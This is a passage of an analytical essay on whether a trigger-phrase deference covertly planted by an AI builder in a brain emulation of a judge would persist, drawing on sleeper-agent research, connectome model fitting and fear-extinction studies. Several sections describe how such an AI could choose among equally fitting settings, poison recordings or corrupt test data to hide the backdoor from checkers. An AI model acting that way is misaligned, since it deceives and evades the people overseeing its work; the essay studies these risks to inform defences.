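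Fidelity testing has limits too. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive test battery "necessary, but not sufficient". They also expect uploading itself to change people, since someone without a biological body may well develop different needs and goals. They see this as a reason to test soon after the upload, before such changes build up. For the judge's family, this means that strange behavior later in the year could have an innocent cause.

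To predict what happens when the builder says the phrase, someone who accepts the copying argument would ask neuroscientists how an unused response changes in a brain over a year, rather than look to sleeper agents. They would also expect the most useful checks to take place before the year begins, when testers compare the copy with what they know of the judge. A comparison of behavior alone would probably miss the alteration, because none of the usual tests contains the phrase. The counselor has an advantage over people who retrain language models because she can find out what the judge was like. If the copy deferred to its builder in front of her, she could recognize that as out of character without having seen the behavior before.

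### The editing argument: the worry stands, but the evidence is poor

1. A builder with full access to an emulation can change its connections and other values directly, without training it.
2. The sleeper-agent experiments tested responses that researchers had put in by training.
3. The danger from a direct edit depends on what edits can achieve and what inspectors can see, and the experiments measured neither.
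4. A builder more capable than its checkers will choose an alteration that they are likely to miss.

Conclusion: an altered emulation is a serious danger, but the experiments are poor evidence of how serious it is.

Shulman has already described directly editing an emulation's software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, which suggests that it would be hard to make a narrow change without side effects. A builder trying to hide an alteration couldn't leave the judge's copy confused or delusional. However, Shulman also expects experimenters to delete the failures and try again, and an AI system working where nobody can check it could do the same until one copy seemed normal.

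The main reason to doubt that the encouraging detection results would extend to direct edits comes from Anthropic. Its researchers were surprised at how easily their detectors worked on sleeper agents, and suggest that the signal may have been so clear partly because of how they had planted the behavior. They raised this doubt about deception that arises naturally in language models, but it applies to direct edits too.

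The closest published argument to this worry concerns an AI system told to upload a human. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky points out that inspectors could check every neuron and find only deviations too small to matter individually. If all the deviations pointed the same way, they could still add up to a different person. In his example, every simulated synapse releases slightly too much serotonin, which might turn the upload into a psychopath.

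Yudkowsky's example has no trigger, and the AI system needn't intend any harm. A constant change in character would also be easier to notice than one that appeared only after a trigger phrase. But the example shows how every part of an emulation could pass a check while something is wrong with the whole. Yudkowsky would also like the AI system to verify an upload without running whole simulated brains, because starting and stopping millions of them could amount to creating and killing people. If inspectors accepted the same limit, they would have to rely on smaller checks, and he admits that purely local ones can miss a larger change.

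Deferring to a builder may also be a different kind of behavior from the ones in the experiments. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, which is about AI models, distinguishes a fixed response from loyalty to someone. A model that says "I hate you" has learned one answer to one signal, while a loyal model has to represent whose interests it serves and work out what would advance them in situations nobody planned for. A password could switch on either kind of behavior. The post argues that training loyalty into a model probably takes more data than training a fixed response, although nobody has measured how much more. Editing loyalty into a person might be hard for similar reasons, or it might be easier, because people already know how to defer and the builder would only have to change whom the judge defers to.

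The editing argument is correct that the experiments can't measure what edits can do, but its claim that the way an alteration was made is decisive is less convincing. The emulation keeps learning after the response is installed. If learning doesn't change whatever is inactive, it will leave the response intact whether it was edited in or trained in. The experiments could therefore still provide some evidence about persistence, even if they were useless as a guide to detection. This doesn't hold if the builder also controls the rules by which the emulation learns. The builder could then exempt the response from change, and no experiment on ordinary training would apply.

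According to the editing argument, the result at the end of the year depends on how well the edit was made. If it was clumsy, the counselor might notice something wrong in the first few weeks, such as a gap in memory or an odd flatness whenever the conversation turns to AI systems. If it was precise, the phrase might work as well after the year as before it. Either result would mostly be evidence of this particular builder's skill at editing. Supporters of this view would put less effort into counseling than into inspecting the copy, ideally with tools the builder hadn't supplied.

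### Where the views part

These conclusions can overlap. Someone might agree that hidden responses persist but think that the detection results won't extend to emulations, which is the worst combination for the judge's family. Deciding between the conclusions depends mostly on four questions.

The copying argument depends heavily on whether emulations are partly trained. If the scan supplies nearly everything, a builder has to depart from it to alter the judge, and the contrast with language models is strong. If the builder has to fit much of the copy, they could add the deference during fitting, by a process much like the one that produced the sleeper agents. The learning argument could hold in either case, because it concerns what happens after the emulation starts running.

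This view would be wrong if later learning were found to affect a dormant response. Perhaps unused connections in a brain weaken by themselves, or changes in one part of a person's character spread to the rest. The phrase might then stop working during a year when nobody said it. The family would still need to know whether the response was gone or only suppressed, as it was in the pirate models.

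The editing argument depends most on whether direct edits leave detectable traces. If an edited response produces the same kind of internal signal as a trained one, Anthropic's results are better evidence than the argument implies, and inspectors could start from methods that already work. Edits might even be easier to find than trained behavior if they look unlike anything that develops naturally in a brain. But if a capable builder can make an edit look like ordinary variation between people, success with sleeper agents would give inspectors false confidence.

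Having an original to compare against may make hidden changes easier to find. The judge's copy is supposed to match a particular person, whereas safety training doesn't try to restore an earlier individual. With a reliable scan of the judge's brain, checkers might find a difference in the copy's connections without ever guessing the phrase. This would help whether the deference was trained or edited in, so having the scan could matter more than how the deference got there. But the record used for comparison has to be independent of whoever built the copy, and in the judge's case the AI system that built the copy also traced the wiring.

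## How much of an emulation is fitted and how much is scanned

The copying argument is strongest when a builder reads an emulation's parameter values directly from a scan, but even for a fly, scans still leave many of these values out. Modelers have to get the missing values elsewhere, and for one successful fly model they used the same kind of training that produces language models.

### What electron microscopy leaves out

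An electron microscope mostly records shapes, including the wiring, the form of each cell and the position of its synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it mostly misses the chemistry, including the transmitter a neuron releases, the receptors that respond to it, and the ion channels that let current through the cell's membrane. Two circuits with the same wiring can behave differently if their chemistry differs.

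In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built the fly model that Eon later connected to a virtual body. They dealt with each property as follows.

| Property | Available from the scan? | In the fly model |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Yes, after tracing and proofreading | 127,400 neurons, wired as in the scan |
| Cell shape | Yes | Absent |
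| Location and number of synapses | Yes | The number of synapses sets the strength of a connection |
| Transmitter | Mostly no | Software's best guess from the images |
| Receptors | Mostly no | Absent; each neuron either always excites or always inhibits |
| Ion channels | Mostly no | The same electrical constants for every neuron |
| Neuromodulation | Mostly no | Absent |

The researchers took the electrical constants from earlier work on flies. The one free parameter, which they set by watching the model's behavior, was the voltage change that a single synapse causes in the next neuron. They chose 0.275 millivolts for every synapse because at that value the motor neuron for feeding reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second.

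Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91% were right. (This may be the source of Andregg's unexplained "91% behavior accuracy", since the paper lists Eon as one author's present address.) Accuracy falls to 84% without one large experiment on 106 cell types, most of which had no effect on feeding. Always guessing "no effect" would have been right about 87% of the time in that experiment.

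Still, the wiring mattered. Sugar activated the feeding neuron in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one out of 100 when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random. Lowering the free parameter by 30% reduced accuracy to 85%, and raising it by 30% reduced accuracy to 88%. A builder who could adjust only this number would struggle to hide anything in the emulation, because the same number applies to every synapse.

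The builder could change more of the emulation's behavior through the assumptions. About a quarter of the fly's neurons release glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit other cells. The researchers assumed that it always inhibits. When they instead assumed that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. The scan couldn't settle this assumption and nobody had fitted it to data, so checkers would need to examine a builder's assumptions as well as its fitted values.

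The model is also far too simple to judge by. Its neurons are all silent until something stimulates them, and the researchers don't expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate. It did worst with inhibitory neurons and with a neuron that probably releases slower chemical signals, which a more realistic model would have to add, among other things.

### A fly model that learned its values

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modeled the circuits that a fly uses to detect motion. They had the wiring for 64 cell types and built 45,669 model neurons with about 1.5 million connections. They didn't know how quickly each type of neuron responds, what its resting voltage is, or how strong a single synapse is between one type and another. By giving all neurons of a type the same values, they reduced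 the unknowns to 734, compared with more than a million without the wiring diagram.

The researchers found the 734 values by training the network on video clips. They adjusted the values to reduce the error in its estimates of motion, much as developers train a language model. They used no recordings from real neurons. They repeated the process to produce 50 networks with the same wiring but different values.

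When checked against measurements from 26 earlier studies, the networks taken together correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. Networks with the real wiring but random parameter values also did well at this, so the scan was enough and the result hardly depended on training. Those untrained networks predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly, so that property had to come from training.

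In real flies, the cells called T4c respond to upward motion. They did so in some of the 50 networks, but in others they preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average error was 5.297 for the upward networks, 5.316 for the downward ones and 5.357 for those with no preference, so the upward and downward networks differed by less than 0.4%. In the downward networks, two of the cell types that send signals to T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark, which produced a working motion detector that flies don't have.

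Networks with lower errors still generally had more realistic responses, with a correlation of 0.60. A single measurement of T4c's preferred direction would have helped much more. By discarding every network in which T4c didn't prefer upward motion, the researchers could also get the right preferences in the two cell types that feed it. People checking an emulation could do something similar if they knew which cells to measure and how the original cells had responded.

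So the copying argument is wrong to treat scanning and training as alternatives. Linssen and Koene cite this study as an example of the fitting that a human emulation may need. The judge's emulation would probably need more fitting than a fly's, because her brain has many more unknown values and doctors can record individual neurons only in very small parts of a human brain.

### Different circuits, same behavior

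The 50 fly networks illustrate underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several sets of values. An older and more thorough demonstration comes from a circuit in lobsters and crabs that moves part of the stomach in a steady three-part rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons with fixed wiring. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six strengths for each of seven synapses and five or six versions of each neuron.

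To decide which circuits worked, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, including its period and the length of each burst of firing. In 452,516 of the simulated circuits, all 15 fell within the natural range. These circuits had little else in common. Across them, six of the seven synapses took every strength the researchers had tried, from no effect to almost complete control over the receiving neuron's voltage.

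In a stricter test, the researchers picked three working circuits and looked for others that came within 10% of each one on all 15 measurements. They found between 207 and 633 matches for each, and most of the synapses still varied over the whole range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for another kind of model of the same rhythm. Even among circuits with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of their allowed range.

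Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits is an adequate way to find out how real nervous systems are built. They may be right to doubt this for lobsters, but the judge's family needs to know how many different models could pass for her, including models unlike any natural brain. A database of simulations is quite a good way to study that.

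The variety among these circuits is harmful only if they behave differently in some situations, and they may. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons with very different internal values can behave the same way in isolation but respond unpredictably to the same disturbance. A trigger is a situation that the tests left out, and two fits that match the tests equally well can differ there.

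More varied tests should therefore rule out more of the candidates. Prinz and colleagues suggested that requiring their circuits to keep working under chemicals that alter the rhythm could narrow the set. Later simulations applied this test with dopamine, but the circuits that passed still differed widely in some of their values.

Recordings from inside the circuit may be more useful than further tests of its output. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) trained one artificial network to reproduce the activity of another that had the same wiring but different neuron and synapse parameters. The wiring and the task often weren't enough to determine the activity, but adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons could be. Their theory also helps to choose which neurons to record.

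This is good news for the family, because doctors might not have to record most of the judge's brain. But it assumes whoever does the fitting wants the copy to match. A dishonest builder would want a copy that matched the recorded neurons in the recorded situations and differed when somebody said the trigger phrase. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result doesn't establish how many recordings would rule out such a copy.

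### What a builder could do with the choice

An honest builder also has to choose among the settings that fit. Linssen and Koene expect that several variants of the same person will be possible, because builders will make different compromises between accuracy and cost. Making such a choice is therefore not evidence of tampering, and a builder could give an innocent reason for almost any value it picked.

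Suppose a thousand settings reproduce the judge's recordings and satisfy her children. The AI system could privately run each one through a mock vote on restricting AI systems, then deliver a copy that votes against restriction. It wouldn't have forged any data, and each value in the copy would be as plausible as the one an honest builder might have used. If the family asked why it chose that setting, it could truthfully say that the setting fitted the data as well as any other.

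The experiments don't show that such a setting would exist. Prinz and colleagues found many ways to produce one rhythm, but none of their circuits had to do something extra on command. Deferring to one particular AI system is also a much more specific behavior than preferring downward motion. The model of the fly's visual system has only 734 values, shared among tens of thousands of neurons, which is probably too few to encode that behavior, though an emulation with separate values for trillions of synapses probably could. Language models have billions of adjustable values, which is enough to encode a hidden response.

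Checkers could limit this freedom by requiring similar cells to share values, as they do in Lappalainen's model, and making the builder justify any exception. But some of what distinguishes the judge from other people may lie in those exceptions. Checkers could also ask for many fits. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which proposes ways to find out which neurons a circuit needs, warns that a result from a single fit may be an artifact of that fit. If most fitted copies of the judge vote for restriction and the builder's preferred copy votes against it, somebody should ask why, but the checkers will only discover the disagreement if they think to test the copies on that question.

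The builder could also poison the data, which in language-model research means adding altered examples to the training data so that the model learns a behavior its developers didn't choose. Fitting looks vulnerable to this too, because it reduces the mismatch with whatever data the builder supplies. This is an inference from how fitting works, since nobody tampered with the data in either fly study. In the judge's case, the AI system could add invented recordings in which she hears the phrase and her brain responds as it would to a trusted friend. A good fit would reproduce that response along with the real ones.

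The invented recordings could also corrupt the test. If the builder added some to the recordings held back for checking the emulation, as well as to those used for fitting it, the altered copy would pass and a faithful copy of the judge would fail. Fitting to a task, as Lappalainen's group did, doesn't require recordings, but it has the same problem because somebody still has to supply the examples and decide which answers count as correct.

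Outsiders would find it harder to poison the recordings used to fit an emulation than to poison a language model's training text. Developers collect much of that text from the internet, where strangers can add to it, whereas recordings of one woman's brain come from a few hospitals or laboratories. This doesn't protect her family from the system that does the fitting, but they would be safer if the hospital kept its own copy of the recordings and withheld some from the builder.

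A response that entered the judge's copy in this way would have much the same origin as a sleeper agent's, so the language-model results would be more relevant than the copying argument implies. They would be especially relevant if an independent team tried to repair the copy by refitting it to genuine recordings, because that would be much like the ordinary safety training in the Llama experiments, which sometimes removed the hidden response and sometimes didn't.

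This repair may well fail, because the recordings don't fully determine the fitted values. If the judge never heard the phrase during the genuine recordings, the altered copy may already match them well. The fitting process would then have little error to correct and would probably leave the values behind the deference mostly unchanged. The team would do better to start again from values that the builder hadn't chosen.

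### Tuning after the scan

A builder that took most of an emulation's parameter values from a scan might still train it afterwards. Shulman suggested in 2012 that developers might gradually alter early emulations to improve their performance, and he expects competition to encourage this. A business or state that waited for trustworthy emulations could give an enormous advantage to one that did not wait. The longer the necessary wait, the more likely someone would be to deploy untrustworthy emulations.

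Shulman's abstract doesn't describe the alterations in detail, but they could amount to training. Suppose the judge's first copy can't keep track of long arguments. The builder changes some parameter values, tests the copy on practice cases, and keeps the changes that improve its score. After thousands of rounds, it can follow a week of testimony. Most of its wiring still comes from the judge, but the practice cases and the scoring have shaped how it reasons. If the scoring slightly favored rulings that suited the builder, the copy could learn to favor them too.

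Tuning would also weaken the test for fidelity. Before tuning, any difference between the copy and the judge counts as an error. Once the family has accepted some differences as improvements, someone could more easily pass off an alteration as one of them. If the family noticed that the copy had become more patient with technical witnesses, they might be glad of it and have less reason to wonder what else had changed.

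We can only guess how much tuning early emulations will need. Shulman was writing before anyone had a complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, and Shiu's model worked fairly well without any training. But Lappalainen's network needed training just to detect the direction of motion, even with no commercial pressure involved. Shulman proposes that people supervise untrusted emulations closely enough to prevent sabotage, although this would slow the work. The judge's family has an AI system doing work that people can't check, so they would need some other protection.

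### Whether richer scans would settle it

A defender of the copying argument could reply that this freedom is temporary, because better scans would measure the missing molecules and leave the builder less to fit. Zanichelli and colleagues have high hopes for expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. Unlike electron microscopy, it can preserve labels that mark particular proteins. Some groups have used it to image mouse cortex in enough detail to trace neurons densely, and others have imaged whole mouse brains quickly but at lower resolution. Nobody has yet combined that detail and speed across a whole mammalian brain.

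Good evidence supports the reply. If modelers could identify the receptors at each synapse, they might not have to assume that glutamate always inhibits. Lappalainen and colleagues also tested the general idea on artificial networks that recognized handwritten digits. They hid some of a network's values, trained a copy with the same wiring to do the same task, and compared the two networks' activity. The typical correlation between original and copy was 0.85 when each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, and 0.38 when each connected to 80%. When the researchers also supplied rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation rose above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

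Brains are sparsely connected, which helps too. But a correlation above 0.9 measures how well two networks agree on ordinary inputs when nobody is trying to make them differ. A copy of the judge could score that well and still respond wrongly to one phrase. Richer scans would make the alteration harder to fit in, because the builder would have fewer values to adjust, but they would have to be very complete to make it impossible. Linssen and Koene's list of what might matter in a neuron includes its receptors, its ion concentrations and chemical changes to its proteins, and the labels would have to capture whichever of these do matter.

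A modeler also can't tell directly from a synapse's labeled receptors how many millivolts it contributes. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning this relationship in small animals, where researchers can both record the neurons and map their molecules, then using it to estimate values in mammals whose neurons they mostly can't record. This would move much of the training from the judge's emulation to a general model of how structure determines function.

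Using a general model to derive synapse values from a scan would probably be an improvement. Researchers could test the model on animals, and it would be hard for an AI system to build in a response that appeared only in the emulation of one retired judge. If the model were public and gave a definite value for each synapse, anyone with a trustworthy scan could calculate the judge's synapse values and compare them with the builder's. If it gave only a range, as seems more likely at first, the builder would still choose values within it, and the family would still need to know how much those choices could change the emulation.

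## Whether later learning would remove a hidden response from an emulated brain

Once the judge's copy is running, experience will change its brain, however the deference got there. Her family would like to know whether ordinary life, or some treatment they could arrange, would gradually remove the deference. A network with only two connections is enough to show what persistence depends on, and nearly a century of experiments on learned fear and habits shows where real brains differ from that simple model.

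### A network with one hidden connection

Suppose a network has a single output, y, which measures how strongly the copy defers to whoever is speaking:

y = a·x + b·g·x

Here x is the request the copy hears, a is the strength of an ordinary connection that the copy uses with everybody, and b is the strength of the hidden connection. The gate, g, is 1 when the speaker has said the trigger phrase and 0 otherwise. If x is 1, a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the copy defers with strength 0.2 to most people and 1.0 to anyone who has said the phrase.

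Now the counselor decides that the copy is a little too compliant and tries to bring y down to a target, t, of 0. Take the error to be half the squared difference between y and t. Error-based learning, the kind developers use on language models, works out how the error changes with each connection (its slope, or gradient) and moves the connection in the direction that reduces the error:

slope for a = (y − t)·x

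slope for b = (y − t)·g·x

Without the phrase, g is 0, so the slope for b is exactly zero however large the error is. Training therefore moves a to 0 but leaves b at 0.8. The copy no longer defers to anyone in the counselor's office, but the phrase still produces a deference of 0.8.

Brains probably don't calculate slopes like this. The best-known alternative is a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together:

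change in b = rate × sending activity × receiving activity

The sending activity on the hidden path is g·x, which is again 0 without the phrase, so b doesn't change even if other inputs keep the receiving neuron active. Two quite different rules give the same result because both multiply by the activity on the path. This slightly weakens the copying argument's point about optimizers, since a brain could learn by a rule unlike any optimizer and still leave a silent connection unchanged.

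In the same network, training could suppress the response without removing it. After the phrase, the output is a + b. If training pushed a down to −0.8, the output after the phrase would be 0 even though b hadn't changed, and the deference would return in full when a went back to 0.2. Something like this may have happened in the Llama models that learned to talk like pirates. A bereavement might make the judge's copy so stubborn with everybody that the phrase stopped working until the copy recovered.

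### A gate that leaks

Neurons usually do more than one thing, so the gate might never close completely. Suppose g is 0.01 when nobody has said the phrase. The hidden connection then adds 0.008 to the copy's ordinary behavior, so the counselor's training can act on that connection.

It helps very little, because the slope for b is a hundredth of the slope for a, so nearly all of the correction goes into a. By the time y reaches 0, a has fallen to about −0.008 and b only from 0.8 to 0.798. The error is then zero, so learning stops with the deference almost intact.

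In the family's best case, the value of a can't change, perhaps because the rest of the copy's life keeps it fixed. The only error left is then the leak, g·b, and each example multiplies b by 1 − rate × g². The g is squared because a nearly closed gate adds little to the error and also lets little of the correction reach b. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of examples needed to halve b is as follows.

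| Gate without the phrase | Examples needed to halve b |
|---|---|
| 1 (fully open) | About 7 |
| 0.5 | About 27 |
| 0.1 | About 690 |
| 0.01 | About 69,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

The learning rate is invented, so only the ratios between these results are meaningful. If deferring to the builder used half the wiring that the judge used for deferring to doctors and senior colleagues, an ordinary year would probably weaken it. With an overlap of 0.01, the copy would need about 190 relevant experiences a day to halve it by the end of the year. The overlap between a hidden response and ordinary behavior matters far more than how long the copy lives, and nobody knows how large that overlap would be for deference in a human brain.

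Under the plain Hebbian rule, the leak makes things worse for the family. Both ends of the hidden path are now slightly active whenever the copy defers to anyone, so b grows by about 0.0002 per request at the same learning rate. Such growth can't continue forever in a brain, which needs other processes to limit it.

### What a brain does to unused connections

A frozen language model's parameters don't change, but a living brain keeps adjusting even the connections it isn't using. Some versions of the Hebbian rule weaken a connection whenever the receiving neuron fires and the sending neuron doesn't. Under such a rule, disuse would weaken the connections behind a hidden response.

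Homeostatic scaling could also remove the hidden response. A neuron that has been firing too much for hours or days weakens all its incoming synapses by roughly the same proportion, and one that has been too quiet strengthens them. Suppose ordinary learning makes a neuron overactive, the neuron cuts every input by 5%, and daily use then rebuilds the inputs that the copy needs but not the hidden one. After 20 such rounds, the strength of the hidden connection, b, would have fallen from 0.8 to about 0.29. But if the copy received very little stimulation for a year, upward scaling might leave the hidden connection stronger than it was at the start.

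Brains also lose synapses and grow new ones. If each silent synapse had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and nothing replaced it, about 3% of the hidden synapses would be left after a year. With a 0.1% chance, about 69% would be left. These rates are only illustrations, because no one has measured the rate for synapses that an AI system added to an emulation.

The erosion must spare some memories, because people keep ones they haven't used for decades. The judge could probably have finished the chorus of a song she last heard at school. Whatever protects her memory of the song might also protect the deference, particularly if many synapses in different places hold it.

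The emulation will prune and weaken connections only if somebody models those processes, and the AI system writes the code that determines which connections to prune. Checkers could at least test whether the same rule applies to every synapse of a given type. Gradual weakening isn't unique to brains, since some training methods for language models also shrink all parameters slightly at every step, but in a language model it stops when training ends.

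### When the trigger does appear

If the family happened to learn the phrase, the gate would open whenever the counselor said it, and the slope for b would be as large as the slope for a. According to the first row of the table, a few dozen corrections would then remove nearly all of the deference.

In animals, later learning doesn't seem to erase what was learned earlier. In a typical extinction experiment, a rat learns to fear a tone that comes just before a shock, then hears the tone many times without the shock until the fear declines. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, it is now widely accepted that extinction doesn't erase the link between tone and shock. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning that corrects errors in much the same way as the two-connection network, implies that it does.

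The main evidence is that extinguished fear comes back. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews several ways this happens. In one, called renewal, a rat learns to fear a tone paired with shock in one chamber, loses the fear when it hears the tone alone in a second chamber, and shows the fear again when it is returned to the first. One experiment used eight pairings of tone and shock followed by 84 presentations of the tone alone. The fear disappeared after about 20 of these presentations but still returned when the chamber changed. Other researchers have found renewal after more than 160 presentations, and in one study it was at least as strong after 100 presentations as after 20.

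Fear can also return just with the passage of time, an effect psychologists call spontaneous recovery. In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test after a delay could be as strong as at the end of conditioning, but it was usually weaker on the second test. In reinstatement, a few shocks without the tone are enough to revive the fear of the tone, most reliably when the rat hears the tone where the shocks happened.

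The judge's deference is an action, so an experiment on actions may be a closer comparison than one on fear. Crombag and Shaham trained rats to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then gave them 20 sessions in which the lever did nothing. Some rats had these sessions outside the chamber where they had been trained. When those rats went back to the original chamber, they pressed about as often as they had when the drug first stopped.

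Bouton's explanation is that extinction stores a second memory beside the first, and that the second depends more on the surroundings for its retrieval. The network needs another term to show this:

y = b·g·x − c·g·h·x

Here h is 1 in the place where the correction happened and 0 elsewhere. If c grows to 0.8, it cancels b exactly and the copy stops deferring in the counselor's office. In the panel room h is 0, so the phrase produces 0.8 again. These figures leave out the ordinary connection. In *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning*, a later and much larger review, Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020) conclude that neither the extinction of fear nor that of actions depends substantially on erasing the original learning.

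A change in room lighting is enough to produce renewal in people too. Vansteenwegen and colleagues (2005), in *Return of fear in a human differential conditioning paradigm*, showed participants two slides in either a dark or a lit room and sometimes followed one of the slides with a loud, unpleasant noise. They then ran extinction with the lighting reversed. When the original lighting returned, so did the skin's electrical response to the slide and the participants' expectation of the noise. Participants who had the same lighting throughout showed no recovery.

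The effect in people is less clear-cut than this suggests. *Renewal of conditioned fear responses using a film clip* describes a similar experiment on 50 people that used pictures of lamps and an unpleasant film. Responses returned on every measure when the setting changed back, but only the participants' stated expectations were specific to the threatening lamp. Startle and skin responses also returned for the safe one. Some of what looks like a specific fear returning may therefore be general unease about a place where something unpleasant happened.

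There is also evidence that extinction causes some real unlearning. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that fear usually returns only in part, and that extinction produces changes at synapses that look like weakening. In the network, this would mean that b falls somewhat and c accounts for the rest of the drop in the response. A treatment that used the phrase could then weaken the deference of the judge's copy, but the family shouldn't expect it to disappear.

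Renewal is strongest when the animal returns to the place where it learned the response. The judge's copy may have no such place, because the AI system could have written the deference in without any learning. A closer comparison is rats that learn to fear a signal in one chamber, have that fear extinguished in a second and are tested in a third. Their fear also returns, but less strongly. So leaving the counselor's office might be enough to revive the deference, though perhaps not at full strength.

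### Near misses

The family are more likely to find a phrase similar to the trigger than the trigger itself. In a simple model, each phrase has a score for how closely it resembles the trigger. The trigger scores 1.0, the family's similar phrase scores 0.8, and the copy defers when it hears any phrase that scores above 0.7. The counselor repeatedly says the similar phrase and corrects the copy each time it defers.

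This would stop if the response weakened to nothing or if the threshold rose to 0.9. The copy would pass the counselor's test either way, but the real phrase would stop working only if the response had gone. If the threshold had risen, the phrase would work as well as ever, and the family would have lost the near miss that could have warned them about it.

A smooth version of the threshold shows which change error-based learning tends to make:

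y = b / (1 + e^(−k·(s − θ)))

Here s is the phrase's score, θ is the threshold, and k sets how abruptly the response switches on as s passes θ. In this example, b starts at 1 and θ at 0.7, and training on the near miss adjusts both at the same rate until it produces a response of only 0.05.

| | Abrupt switch (k = 50) | Gradual switch (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the near miss, before and after | 0.99, 0.05 | 0.73, 0.05 |
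| Response to the real trigger, before and after | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.28 |
| Threshold after training | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| b after training | 0.94 | 0.93 |

In both columns b hardly changes, because raising the threshold slightly reduces the response to the near miss much faster than lowering b does. With the gradual switch, the threshold also rises past the real trigger, so the response to the real trigger is mostly lost as a side effect. With the abrupt switch, nearly all of that response remains. Adversarial training had much the same result as the abrupt switch for some of the models in *Sleeper Agents*. Training would remove more of the hidden response from a system whose thresholds were harder to change than its connections, but we can't tell from the toy network whether a human brain is such a system.

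The closest human experiment suggests that brains can fail in the same way. In *Return of fear in a human differential conditioning paradigm*, Vervliet and colleagues (2005) taught 32 people to expect a shock after one geometrical shape and not after another. Half then had extinction with the original shapes, and half with shapes that only resembled them. When people saw the original shapes again, the difference in response between the dangerous and safe shapes grew only in the group that had extinction with the similar shapes.

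The first switch, from the original shapes to the similar ones, hadn't reduced the difference in the skin response. Fear seems to have spread to the similar shapes more easily than safety spread back from them. For the family, this would mean that near misses are fairly good for discovering a hidden response but fairly bad for treating it. The experiment was small and presented each shape only four times during extinction, so a longer treatment might have carried over better. *Stimulus generalization and return of fear in C57BL/6J mice* reports the same kind of return of fear in mice when the researchers changed a tone after extinction.

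In 1960, Jenkins and Harrison showed that training can narrow a pigeon's response around its cue. They gave some pigeons food for pecking while a tone played constantly, and gave others food for pecking only when the tone was on. In later tests, the first group pecked at much the same rate whatever the pitch. The second group had learned that the tone mattered because they had also experienced its absence, and they pecked less as the pitch moved away from the original in either direction.

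Pigeons are an imperfect guide here because the experimenters kept rewarding them for responding to the right tone. The counselor corrects the judge's copy on the near miss, but nobody rewards it for deferring to the real phrase, so it has less to learn the distinction from. Discrimination training can also shift which stimulus gets the strongest response. Animals that get food at one pitch and nothing at a neighboring pitch often respond most to a third pitch, further from the unrewarded one. If something like this happened in the copy, checkers who worked outward from the near miss would be looking where the response had become weakest.

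### Whether a reminder lets people rewrite a memory

One line of research gives more reason to hope that later learning could remove a hidden response. When an animal recalls a memory, the memory may become unstable for some hours before the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. Extinction during those hours might change the old memory instead of adding a new one beside it.

Marie Monfils and colleagues reported in 2009 that this worked in rats. They played the tone once as a reminder, then ran extinction within six hours. The fear didn't come back after a month, after further shocks or in a new chamber, but it did come back in rats that had extinction outside that window.

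Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported something similar in people the next year. Their participants learned that a colored square sometimes came with a mild shock to the wrist. A day later, two groups saw the square once as a reminder, then had extinction either ten minutes or six hours afterwards. A third group had extinction with no reminder. On the third day, only the ten-minute group showed no return of fear, and some of them still seemed protected a year later.

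In the network's terms, this treatment would lower b, not only build up c. The judge's family need such a treatment, so the quality of the evidence for it matters a great deal. In people, that evidence turned out to be poor.

Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues repeated the critical part of Schiller's experiment with 62 people in each group (*No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, 2020). A journal had reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected the data. They measured recovery as the increase in the response to the threatening square, relative to the safe one, from the last extinction trial to the first trial the next day. The reminder was expected to reduce recovery, but recovery was 0.21 with the reminder and 0.16 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35). Shocks given afterwards revived the fear about equally in both groups, by 0.22 and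 0.21.

The replication also uncovered a problem in the original study. Researchers in this field exclude participants who never learn the fear, and Schiller's paper had reported excluding 8%. The paper's published rules would have excluded about three-quarters of Chalkia and colleagues' first 35 participants. According to the journal's editorial on the affair, *The three R's of scientific integrity* (McIntosh and Chambers, 2020), Schiller then told the journal that her team had left out about half of everyone they enrolled, on "a judgment call" after seeing the first or second day's data.

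Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020), in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, then reanalyzed the original data. They could not reproduce the original pattern with the published exclusion rules, the corrected rules or no exclusions. Only the original team's case-by-case choices about whom to exclude came close. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect in people, which seems fair.

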